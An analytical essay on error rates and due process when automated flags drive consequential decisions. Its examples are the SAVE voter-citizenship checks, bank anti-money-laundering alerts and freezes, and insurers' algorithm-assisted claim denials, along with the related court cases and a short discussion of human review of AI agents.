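The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driving licences, already had much of the evidence the counties needed. It requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a licence, and it keeps copies. The secretary of state's office did not check these records before sending out the lists. When Travis County asked DPS for help, the department at first refused, citing state law. The county later learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already given DPS proof of citizenship.

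The state eventually asked DPS to check the full list. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that officials had found discrepancies between the two sets of records but had still not sent the results to counties. In an April letter to USCIS, Secretary of State Jane Nelson pointed out that licence records can also be wrong. She asked the agency to tell her office if it confirmed that anyone it had flagged was a citizen, but had received no reply three months later.

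### How many flags were wrong

Denton County's results show why SAVE's error rate is hard to measure. Of the 84 voters flagged there, 12 proved they were citizens. Another 14 had said on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and county workers had registered them by mistake. The other 58 did not answer, or the post office returned their notices as undeliverable.

If all 58 were noncitizens, only the 12 proven citizens were false positives, or 14% of the flags. If all 58 were citizens, the false positives numbered 70, or 83%. In general, for *n* flags of which *c* have proved false and *u* remain unresolved,

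*c*/*n* ≤ false share ≤ (*c* + *u*)/*n*.

The two bounds differ by *u*/*n*, which is 69 percentage points here. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives 12 out of 26, or 46%, but this is a fair estimate only if the people whose status the county could determine resemble those whose status it could not.

Denton cancelled the registrations of all 58, although their silence did not prove that they were noncitizens. A noncitizen might ignore the notice for fear of prosecution, but a citizen might also fail to reply because they had moved, mistaken the letter for a scam, or been unable to find a naturalisation certificate within 30 days. People whose notices came back undelivered never had a chance to reply.

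A voter's failure to reply makes a flag more likely to be right only if noncitizens are less likely to reply than citizens are. Suppose half the flags are correct, and 80% of noncitizens and 60% of citizens fail to reply. Of the flagged voters who don't reply, 57% (80/140) would then be noncitizens, compared with 50% of all flagged voters. Denton could not work out the real reply rates from its results, because it had identified its 14 noncitizens from their registration forms rather than from their replies.

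The county's election administrator, Frank Phillips, suspected that most of the flagged voters were citizens, but he cancelled the registrations to comply with the state's instructions. Searching existing records could have narrowed the estimated range for the share who were citizens, even if no voters replied. DPS had registered 37 of the 84, and if its files showed that all 37 were citizens, the lower bound would rise from 14% to at least 44%.

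Results from other counties are also minimums, because some of the people still on the lists may be citizens too.

| County | Voters flagged | Later identified as citizens | Minimum share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
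| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |

The figures for the two Missouri counties assume that everyone removed from the January lists was a citizen. They are not directly comparable with the Texas figures, because Missouri's corrections came from a new search with better data and did not depend on voters answering letters. A Texas county that found few errors may have had more accurate flags or may just have received few replies. The Travis figure is also disputed. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over SAVE alleged that 25% of the county's flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, and Texas did not contest this.

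The Tribune and ProPublica collected results from 97 Texas counties and found that more than 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that a later study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found at least one in five flags were wrong across the four jurisdictions where researchers had detailed data. The center concluded that SAVE works poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen.

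USCIS recently lowered its published accuracy rate from 99% to 98%. As The Washington Times explains, the rate covers only the manual checks that USCIS performs after SAVE's records cast doubt on a claim of citizenship. It therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the flags a county receives are correct.

### The federal verification rule for computer matches

Since 1988 federal law has required agencies to verify some computer matches before acting on them. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act grew out of Congress's concern that inaccurate data could cost people their benefits without a fair process. Its main safeguard, in section 552a(p) of title 5 of the US Code, forbids an agency to cut, stop or finally deny someone's benefits, or take other adverse action, because of a match until it has met three conditions:

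1. The agency must independently verify the information. This means investigating and confirming the specific facts about the person that it intends to rely on, such as whether they really had access to a bank account.
2. It must send the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them.
3. It must wait for the time the programme allows for a reply, or 30 days if the programme sets no deadline.

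The law therefore requires an agency both to check a match and to notify the person, so the agency cannot skip its own investigation by asking the person to prove the match wrong. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) instructs staff who handle benefits for poor, elderly and disabled people to verify all matched data independently and to warn recipients before any adverse action.

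An agency can skip verification if its Data Integrity Board, an internal oversight body, finds that the data are limited to people's identities and the amounts of federal benefits they receive, and has a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. The SSA applies this exception to pension and benefit records from three other federal agencies, and its computers can adjust payments automatically based on those records. The person must still receive notice. A separate exception lets an agency act before the notice period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

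Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a guide written for Congress, explains that the rule applies only when agencies compare computer records to administer federal benefit programmes, including to recover payments and debts, or when they use federal personnel or payroll records. A state or local agency that receives federal data for such a match must also follow the rule. The Act exempts some matches for research, law enforcement, intelligence and tax administration, as well as some fraud investigations by inspectors general.

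The rule does not appear to cover checks of voter rolls, because voter registration is neither a federal benefit programme nor a use of payroll records. If it applied, Missouri could not have suspended voters before verifying the flags. Texas counties that sent 30-day notices would have met the requirements for notice and time to reply, but they could not have cancelled a registration only because the voter did not reply.

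### Who is responsible for checking

Each organisation that handled the flags had a reason to leave the checking to someone else. The SSA warned that its citizenship data, though accurate for its own programmes, might be out of date for other uses. DHS nonetheless assumed the data were accurate when it ran SAVE. Nelson called SAVE the most current and accurate citizenship data available to states, and her spokesperson said the office had not reviewed the flags because it is not an investigative agency. That left county clerks to check the flags, and many passed the work on to the voters.

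The federal government maintains that responsibility lies with the states. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* argues that SAVE disqualifies nobody and never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that it cannot confirm citizenship. This is true when SAVE returns a request to resubmit a case with more information. But according to the district court, SAVE can also return a result such as "Lawful Permanent Resident", which a state would naturally read as a finding that the voter is not a citizen.

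States have advantages in checking SAVE results. They control the voter rolls, can search licence records, and can ask clerks to pull the original registration forms. A clerk in Denton could find the county's own registration errors on those paper forms, which no federal database contained. Once DHS has sent the results, it cannot stop a state from acting too fast, and different states may reasonably want different procedures.

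But DHS can search naturalisation records, which the states cannot, and when it fixes an error in the data, every state benefits. It also signs an agreement with each state that uses SAVE, so it can set conditions. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, these agreements used to require election offices to request a manual search of other federal databases if the first search did not confirm that someone was a citizen. Under the template in use since the 2025 overhaul, election offices are to contact the voter for proof whenever SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen". An inconclusive search therefore leads to the same demand for documents as a finding that the voter is not a citizen.

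Requiring agencies to complete the extra checks may not be enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that is suing over SAVE, cites a finding by Congress's auditors that USCIS lacked adequate controls to ensure that agencies completed them. DHS could withhold bulk access from states that do not report how they resolved their flags. It would then learn from the reports how often SAVE is wrong.

DHS also refers voters flagged as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation, according to Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE. Texas must restore a cancelled registration as soon as the voter shows proof of citizenship, even at the polling place on election day. This makes a wrongful cancellation easier to reverse if the voter finds out about it and brings the right papers, but restoring the registration does not withdraw a criminal referral.

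### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, its affiliates in several states and EPIC sued DHS and the SSA in September 2025. Two months later, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the new SAVE while the case went ahead, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they faced irreparable harm. The plaintiffs later submitted sworn statements from four Texas members, all naturalised citizens. Officials had told all four to prove their citizenship, and two had lost their registrations.

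On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan struck down the new system. She held that it violated the Social Security Act by disclosing Social Security records, and that the Privacy Act did not allow the government to use data collected for benefits and work authorisation to check voters. DHS had also launched the system five months before publishing the required notice, without giving the public a chance to comment. She found that this breached the Privacy Act and made the decision arbitrary under administrative law.

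Sooknanan did not base her ruling on the error rate or the verification rule. She wrote in a footnote that the government had evidently also violated the Privacy Act's accuracy requirements, but she did not rely on that in her decision. She did not decide the plaintiffs' claims under the Constitution and the 1988 Act.

Who was responsible mattered because plaintiffs in federal court must show that the defendant caused their injury. The government said the states had caused it. Sooknanan answered that a state would predictably question a voter's registration after the federal government wrongly suggested that the voter might not be a citizen. This was enough to let the plaintiffs sue, but it did not settle how much Texas was to blame.

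The government disabled the new features. In July a federal judge in Florida ordered it to restore them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, four states that DHS had promised the features in an earlier settlement. On September 4 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. The majority found that the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act too late, and that they were not strong enough anyway. Judge Gregory Katsas, who dissented, thought the new system was probably lawful. The court also agreed to speed up the appeal.

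The government then went to the Supreme Court. It relied mainly on a 1996 law that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship, and that bars other laws from restricting the exchange of this information. It also argued that states have a legal duty to keep accurate voter rolls and that the old version of SAVE gave them little help. By the government's count, the new version had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

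Those figures are a good argument for using SAVE as a screen. At $30 a check, the price used earlier for the bank, investigating all 65 million voters would cost about $2 billion, while investigating the 28,635 it flagged would cost only $860,000. SAVE also found real mistakes, such as the 14 noncitizens whom Denton County had registered, none of whom had voted. It flagged far fewer people than Texas did in 2019, when the state used outdated licence data to label 95,000 voters as potential noncitizens, many of them naturalised.

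The same figures are weaker evidence of a widespread problem. Even if every flag were correct, SAVE would have found fewer than one noncitizen per 2,000 voters. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) gives an earlier, lower rate of about 10,000 flags among 49 million registrations. If at least one in five flags is wrong nationally, as in the Bipartisan Policy Center's four jurisdictions, more than 5,700 of the 28,635 people flagged are citizens. These counts don't include any noncitizens SAVE missed.

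On September 25, the Supreme Court let the new SAVE operate again during the appeal. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election but allows inquiries into individual voters. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Sooknanan's order kept the government from helping states with these individual inquiries before the midterms.

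The three liberal justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm of letting the system run, including the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting. As in the cost rule, she wanted the Court to weigh the harm of wrong flags to voters as well as the harm of losing a useful screen, which the majority had considered.

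The stay is temporary and does not settle whether the new system is lawful. Election experts told News From The States that the stay would have little immediate effect because it came less than six weeks before the midterms (*Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near*, 2026).

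## Freezing bank accounts on a fraud or money-laundering alert

A bank that has reported a customer for money laundering is often forbidden to tell the customer, so the person best placed to correct a mistake may never learn of the report. A Texas county that doubts a voter's citizenship, by contrast, can tell her why and ask to see her papers. In Britain the bank also risks prosecution if it lets suspect money through, and customers have little chance of winning damages if it wrongly holds their payments.

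### From an alert to a restricted account

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a study based on 63 interviews, describes how large banks handle alerts. Monitoring software compares transactions with patterns associated with crime, such as structuring, and raises an alert when it finds a match. A first team of investigators closes alerts that are obviously mistaken. A second team looks for real grounds for concern and can sometimes ask the customer or another bank for information. A third, with more experience and more sources, can recommend that the bank file a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that passes such reports to the police.

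The first two teams are the largest, and banks often staff them with new graduates in countries where wages are low. These teams can have very little time for each alert. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports. It estimated the cost at $4,088 per report, or about $5 per alert, compared with $30 for the half-hour check on the salon owner's deposits in the earlier example.

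Meanwhile, the bank may delay a payment, freeze the account or close it. A delay affects one transaction, so an innocent customer may miss a deadline or lose a sale but can still buy food and pay the rent. A freeze blocks the whole account, including wages that have already arrived, and a small company that cannot pay its suppliers may fail before anyone clears it. Mayer Brown's *POCA Challenges* describes how the British bank NatWest froze the account of Squirrell, a company that traded mobile phones, in March 2005 and declined to discuss its reasons. Squirrell went to court without a lawyer to ask for its money and an explanation.

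Closing an account returns the customer's money but leaves them without an account to use it from until another bank accepts them. It is also the hardest of the three actions to reverse, because a bank has little reason to take back a customer it once suspected.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

People who write about money laundering often say that at least 90% of alerts are false. Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, puts the figure at 95%. Furst's guest post on a software vendor's site, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, gives 90–95% and credits the consultancy PwC. Two academic papers give higher figures, but both take them from earlier publications. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95–98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says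 the rate can exceed 98%.

Redhead traced the industry estimates to reports by the consultancies PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey, which give a range of roughly 70–95%. The oldest is a 2010 PwC report on tuning monitoring software. The most recent, McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020), states in a footnote that more than 90% of alerts are false at most banks.

All these figures depend on what counts as a false positive. Redhead defines the rate as the share of alerts that investigators judged neither unusual nor suspicious. In a process diagram by PwC (2019), the bank treats such alerts as false positives and stops work on them. The rate therefore measures how often investigators close alerts. Some closed alerts will have concerned real laundering, and some reported customers are innocent.

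Banks seldom find out whether a money-laundering alert was right. They learn of mistakes with fraud because customers complain when a bank wrongly blocks a card, and victims complain when it misses a fraud. But "launderers don't leave a calling card", as one investigator told Redhead, and the police rarely tell a bank what became of its reports.

Counts of alerts and reports are better evidence, though they measure much the same thing. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, 19 large US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Since a report can draw on several alerts, the share of alerts that contributed to one may be higher than 4%. EY figures quoted by Redhead range from 14% in retail banking to 0.2% in capital markets. At the community bank in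 the GAO's report, the share was 0.1%. Redhead's interviewees estimated a much higher share, 50–60%, for alerts raised by branch staff, probably because an employee who knows the customer has already ruled out the innocent explanations.

Banks rarely see a result from the reports they file. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted a follow-up inquiry. Since only 4% of alerts become reports, that is roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts. But investigators also search old reports when they open new cases. According to the ABA Banking Journal, between 16% and 40% of FBI investigations in fiscal 2024 had links to bank reports on suspicious activity or large cash transactions, depending on the crime.

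Such links don't show that the reports made a difference. Money Laundering News, a legal blog, notes that FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, cannot connect searches of its database to case outcomes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that the effectiveness of over 90% that FinCEN has advertised is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data.

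### The price of a false alarm

Researchers have estimated the cost of false positives mainly in card fraud, where banks eventually learn which flags were right. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that used 237 facts about each card payment, many describing how the customer had used the card before. On 1.85 million payments not used to train it, the model produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. The researchers estimated the saving at €190,000, or about ten cents per payment screened.

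This study is useful for deciding how much to spend on a better card filter, but it provides little information about frozen accounts, which can do far more harm than a card declined in a shop.

### How little suspicion the law requires

In Britain it is a crime to help move money while knowing or suspecting that it is the proceeds of crime. A bank can protect itself by reporting its suspicion and waiting for consent to make the payment. The authorities have seven working days to refuse, and if they don't reply in that time, the bank can assume they consent. If they refuse, a moratorium begins, and the bank must wait another 31 days unless they consent sooner. This gives them time to decide whether to ask a court to freeze the money. Since 2017, courts have been able to extend the moratorium by up to 186 days.

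*K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors*, a 2006 Court of Appeal case, concerned a company that bought mobile phones for £235,000, including £35,000 in tax, and sold them to a Swiss buyer for £215,200. It expected to profit by reclaiming the tax. NatWest refused to pay the supplier and would not discuss why. The company's lawyer argued that the bank's only grounds were that the goods were phones and the buyer had paid from an offshore account.

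The judges ruled that the bank did not need reasonable grounds for suspicion. It was enough for an employee to think there was a "more than fanciful" possibility that the money was criminal. The court named no percentage, but an employee who believed the 8.3% estimate for the salon owner would probably meet this test. Because paying would have been a crime, the bank's contract with the company was suspended and the company had no right to an order for payment. The authorities had in any case consented 24 days after the company gave its instructions.

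The court defended the system as a reasonable balance because most holds lasted no more than seven working days and the authorities would have to show their evidence to get a longer freeze. This is a fair argument for a low threshold when the restriction is brief, but it is harder to accept for a moratorium that can now last seven months.

According to the GAO, a US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are meant to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation that the bank knows of. This duty does not require the bank to stop the payment or wait for permission, so a bank that thinks the salon owner is probably honest can file a report and leave her account alone.

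US banks still have reasons to be cautious. Redhead reports that FinCEN has fined banks for limiting alerts to the number their staff could handle. Regulators rarely punish a bank for filing too many reports, and US financial institutions filed 4.7 million in fiscal 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency received 872,048 in 2023–24, only about 57,000 of which asked for permission to make a payment.

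### When the bank may not explain

Once a bank has reported a customer, British law makes it an offence, known as tipping off, to reveal the report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. US banks must also keep suspicious activity reports secret from the people they concern. These rules exist because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money and destroy records, but they apply equally to honest customers.

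Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, held accounts with HSBC's private bank. In September 2006 he asked it to send $28.8 million back to another bank, and HSBC told him only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". The authorities consented, and the money moved 13 days after his request. HSBC also delayed a payment of $7,282.50 to a former employee. Shah believed the former employee then told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Within weeks Zimbabwe's central bank was asking Shah about investigations he could not explain. In November HSBC asked him to close his account, less than six weeks after the authorities had approved the first transfer.

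HSBC delayed two more transfers the following year, by nine days and five days. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011) records that investigators found the transfers were not connected with any crime. Shah claimed to have lost more than $300 million because the Zimbabwean authorities seized his assets. If he was right about the cause, the lasting damage occurred because he could not explain a few short delays, and HSBC could not undo it by releasing the money.

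In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), HSBC tried to have Shah's claim dismissed based on its solicitor's statement that unnamed employees had been suspicious. The Court of Appeal refused, because accepting the statement as sufficient would have let any bank decline its customers' instructions without court scrutiny. HSBC would have to prove at trial that someone had suspected Shah. The judges also thought he might at some point be entitled to more information, although they doubted that it would have prevented his losses.

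HSBC won the trial in May 2012, more than five years after the first delay. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2012), a case summary from a solicitors' association, explains that the bank had an implied right to refuse payment while it waited for consent, and did not have to give Shah details of its report. CMS Law-Now's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* (2012) notes that the employee responsible for the reports had kept no formal record of how he made his decisions.

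Other safeguards have to protect the customer when the bank can't give notice. The best time to hear the customer's side is before anyone files a report, when the bank can ask ordinary questions about a payment. The salon owner could then produce her till records without learning that software had flagged her. After filing, the bank has to worry that each question will reveal the report.

After a report, the most reliable protection is a time limit that ends the freeze unless someone acts. The seven-day limit helped Shah even though he did not know it was running. The authorities must also keep any refusal under review. New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007) describes a ruling that they may not withhold consent without good reason and must give it once the reason has gone. That duty helps only if someone looks at the file again, and the customer may not know enough to ask.

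One judge proposed that the authorities tell the court in confidence whether they were investigating. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *K Ltd* because a judge should not hear one side in secret. It also worried that a judge might decide the bank had no real suspicion while the authorities, who were not party to the case, took the opposite view. The court later accepted in *National Crime Agency v N* (2017) that courts can step in during the waiting period, but only in exceptional cases.

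A bank can also freeze only part of an account. Since January 2024, British banks have been allowed to let a customer use the rest of an account as long as the bank holds back the amount it suspects. If £2,000 of a £10,000 balance looks doubtful, the bank can let the customer spend the other £8,000. A mistake still harms an innocent customer, but much less than a full freeze would, and the bank doesn't have to explain anything.

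### AI agents on bank alerts

Banks now use AI agents mainly to speed up investigations. First National Bank of Omaha says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Customers benefit if investigators spend the saved time on checks they used to skip, but decisions may not improve if the bank instead gives each investigator twice as many cases.

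Older machine-learning systems already handle some alerts on their own, usually by closing them. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that was testing a model to score selected alerts from 1 to 100. The software closed the alerts with the lowest scores, and a separate team checked its work. Closing an alert by mistake lets a suspicious payment through but takes nothing from an honest customer. An agent that froze the highest-scoring accounts would need much stronger evidence, even if its high scores were as accurate as its low ones.

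Better models are unlikely to make alerts strong enough for that. Redhead's interviewees thought machine learning could remove 40–50% of false positives. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false and a model removes half of the false ones without losing any correct ones, about 90% of the remaining alerts are still false. Real models also lose some correct alerts. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research, cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

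These models also learn from investigators' past decisions, so they can predict that an investigator would report the salon owner without predicting that she is laundering money. The alert, the model's score and the notes on similar old cases all reflect the same investigators' habits, so an agent that reads all three may have less evidence than it seems to.

Software may also be unable to form the suspicion that British law requires. Shah argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program would not count. In 2010 the Court of Appeal said the law on this might be unclear in theory, but found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. In that case, at least three HSBC employees had been suspicious of each transfer. If a bank's agent held payments and filed reports without human input, the bank might struggle to show that anyone had suspected the customer.

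*CyberAId* (2026), a research design for financial firms, involves people in selected cases. In its example of a criminal impersonating a client, several agents analyse a suspicious order and assemble the evidence. They decide whether to escalate based on their confidence, the value at stake and the bank's legal duties. These criteria don't include how badly a mistake would hurt the customer. For example, a £600 payment may be too small to escalate based on its value, even if it is all the money a family has for rent.

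Supervisors have long wanted banks to show how their monitoring works. Redhead describes examinations that cover which risks the software looks for, how well investigators handle alerts, and whether the bank can explain and repeat the software's results. Results from a fixed rule are easy to repeat, but a language model may write a different assessment of the same file on a second run, so a bank needs to keep the evidence and reasoning behind each decision.

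The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, goes further. Article 76(5) allows banks to use AI for decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely they check a customer. Customers can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a suspicious activity report. The article therefore covers closing an account, but it does not mention temporarily freezing one, though a long freeze can do more harm than a closure.

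A human reviewer also has to examine the case before deciding, not just approve the alert. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about bored employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. The risk is probably greatest for innocent customers whose files look like those of many guilty ones.

### Fraud victims and frozen customers

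Banks that wait too long can also do serious harm. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, counted roughly 186,000 cases in 2024 in which scammers tricked victims into sending money themselves. Losses totaled about £451 million, or about £2,400 per case. Holding suspected criminal money can also keep it available for victims. According to the National Crime Agency, refused consent requests kept at least £240 million from suspected criminals in each of the two years to March 2024.

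When the customer may be the victim of a fraud, the bank can ring them, which mostly avoids the tipping-off problem. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let British banks delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what would help resolve it, and must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

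British law therefore requires better evidence and more explanation for a four-day delay than for a money-laundering hold that can last about 40 days without a court order. The secrecy has a purpose, but the longer hold costs an innocent customer more. If a four-day delay costs an honest customer £50, delaying a £2,400 payment is worthwhile once the chance of fraud passes about 2%. If a 40-day freeze costs the customer £100 a day and would save the same £2,400, the chance has to exceed 62%, a threshold very few alerts would meet, although many would justify the delay.

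Banks may see the difference less clearly because they now pay for more of the fraud they miss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000 each, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. In the United States, Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of AI alerts may become evidence against banks that release suspect payments by older customers. A bank worried about such evidence has a reason to act on every alert, including those its investigators would have closed.

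## Denying health insurance claims on an algorithm's output

A health insurer that refuses to pay for care has to tell the patient, unlike a bank that has reported a customer. But few patients challenge the refusal, and some are too ill to wait for a decision on their appeal. Two large American insurers face lawsuits over their use of software in these decisions. UnitedHealth allegedly used a prediction of how long a patient would need care to set the date on which it stopped paying. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed off automatic denials in batches. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and neither case has reached trial.

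### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After a hospital stay, a member may move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy, and the insurer periodically checks whether she still qualifies.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long such a stay will last. The tool compares the patient with about six million others in a database (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

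According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can refuse coverage, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

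If that account is right, the prediction is used only to schedule a check, which is sensible for weak evidence. The plaintiffs allege that the prediction replaced the doctors' judgment. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

A prediction can be right on average and still wrong for many patients. Suppose five people with similar records turn out to need 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23 days of care. The average is 17, but if payment stops on day 17, two of them lose care they still need. One percent of 17 days is about four hours, so if naviHealth applied its target to each stay, coordinators had little room to adjust for individual patients. If it applied the target to the average of many stays, they had more room, but had to balance each long stay with shorter ones.

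The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that he had the fractures, that appeals were made on his behalf and that the company did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies any liability.

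The case, filed in November 2023, is now mainly about whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let their contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can therefore rule on whether the company followed those documents without deciding whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether nH Predict is accurate.

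The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of its nH Predict tool, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The company may keep the source code and underlying data private. The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company started using both at once, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

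In September 2026 the plaintiffs' expert reports were still outstanding, and no class had been certified, so the suit did not yet formally cover other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had set December 31 as the deadline for requesting class certification and December 2027 as the trial-ready date in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court then extended the deadline for the expert reports to October 14 and asked both sides to propose later dates for the remaining steps. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

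### PxDx and denials in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether Cigna accepts the billed treatment for the listed diagnosis, and marks the claim for denial if it doesn't. According to Potter's summary, the complaint alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. The plaintiffs argue that California law required each claim to be examined individually.

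Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Automatic matching also has a reasonable defence, because if a plan excludes a test for a certain condition, a doctor who reads the whole file will usually reach the same decision. The doctor's review matters when the clinic has entered the wrong code or the file mentions a second condition that justifies the test.

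The case has been hard for patients to bring. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of it proceed in March 2025. He found that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients who see only a denial letter may be unable to tell which system produced it. In August, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff, leaving two and a proposed class.

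### What the appeal figures measure

The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict is, according to the complaint, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. The 93% figure for Michigan's fraud findings is much better evidence because it did not depend on who complained.

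Official figures for Medicare Advantage have the same gap. They cover prior authorisation, in which the insurer must approve a service before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

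Reversals amounted to 9.3% of all denials. Insurers upheld another 2.2% on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. These figures are consistent with very different error rates, depending on who appeals. The table is based on the assumption that every appeal was decided correctly.

| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Correctly denied patients who appealed |
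|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.4% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 18.6% | 4.4% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. That is unlikely, because a doctor with strong evidence has more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate overstate the error rate. But the reversal rate can also understate the error rate if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal and have no relatives to do it for them.

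Appeals do not always reach the correct answer either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied, so a reversed denial may have been reasonable when the insurer made it. Insurers decide the first appeal themselves. If they uphold a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that losing there hurts a plan's quality rating. An insurer may therefore reverse a denial to avoid the risk of losing at that review.

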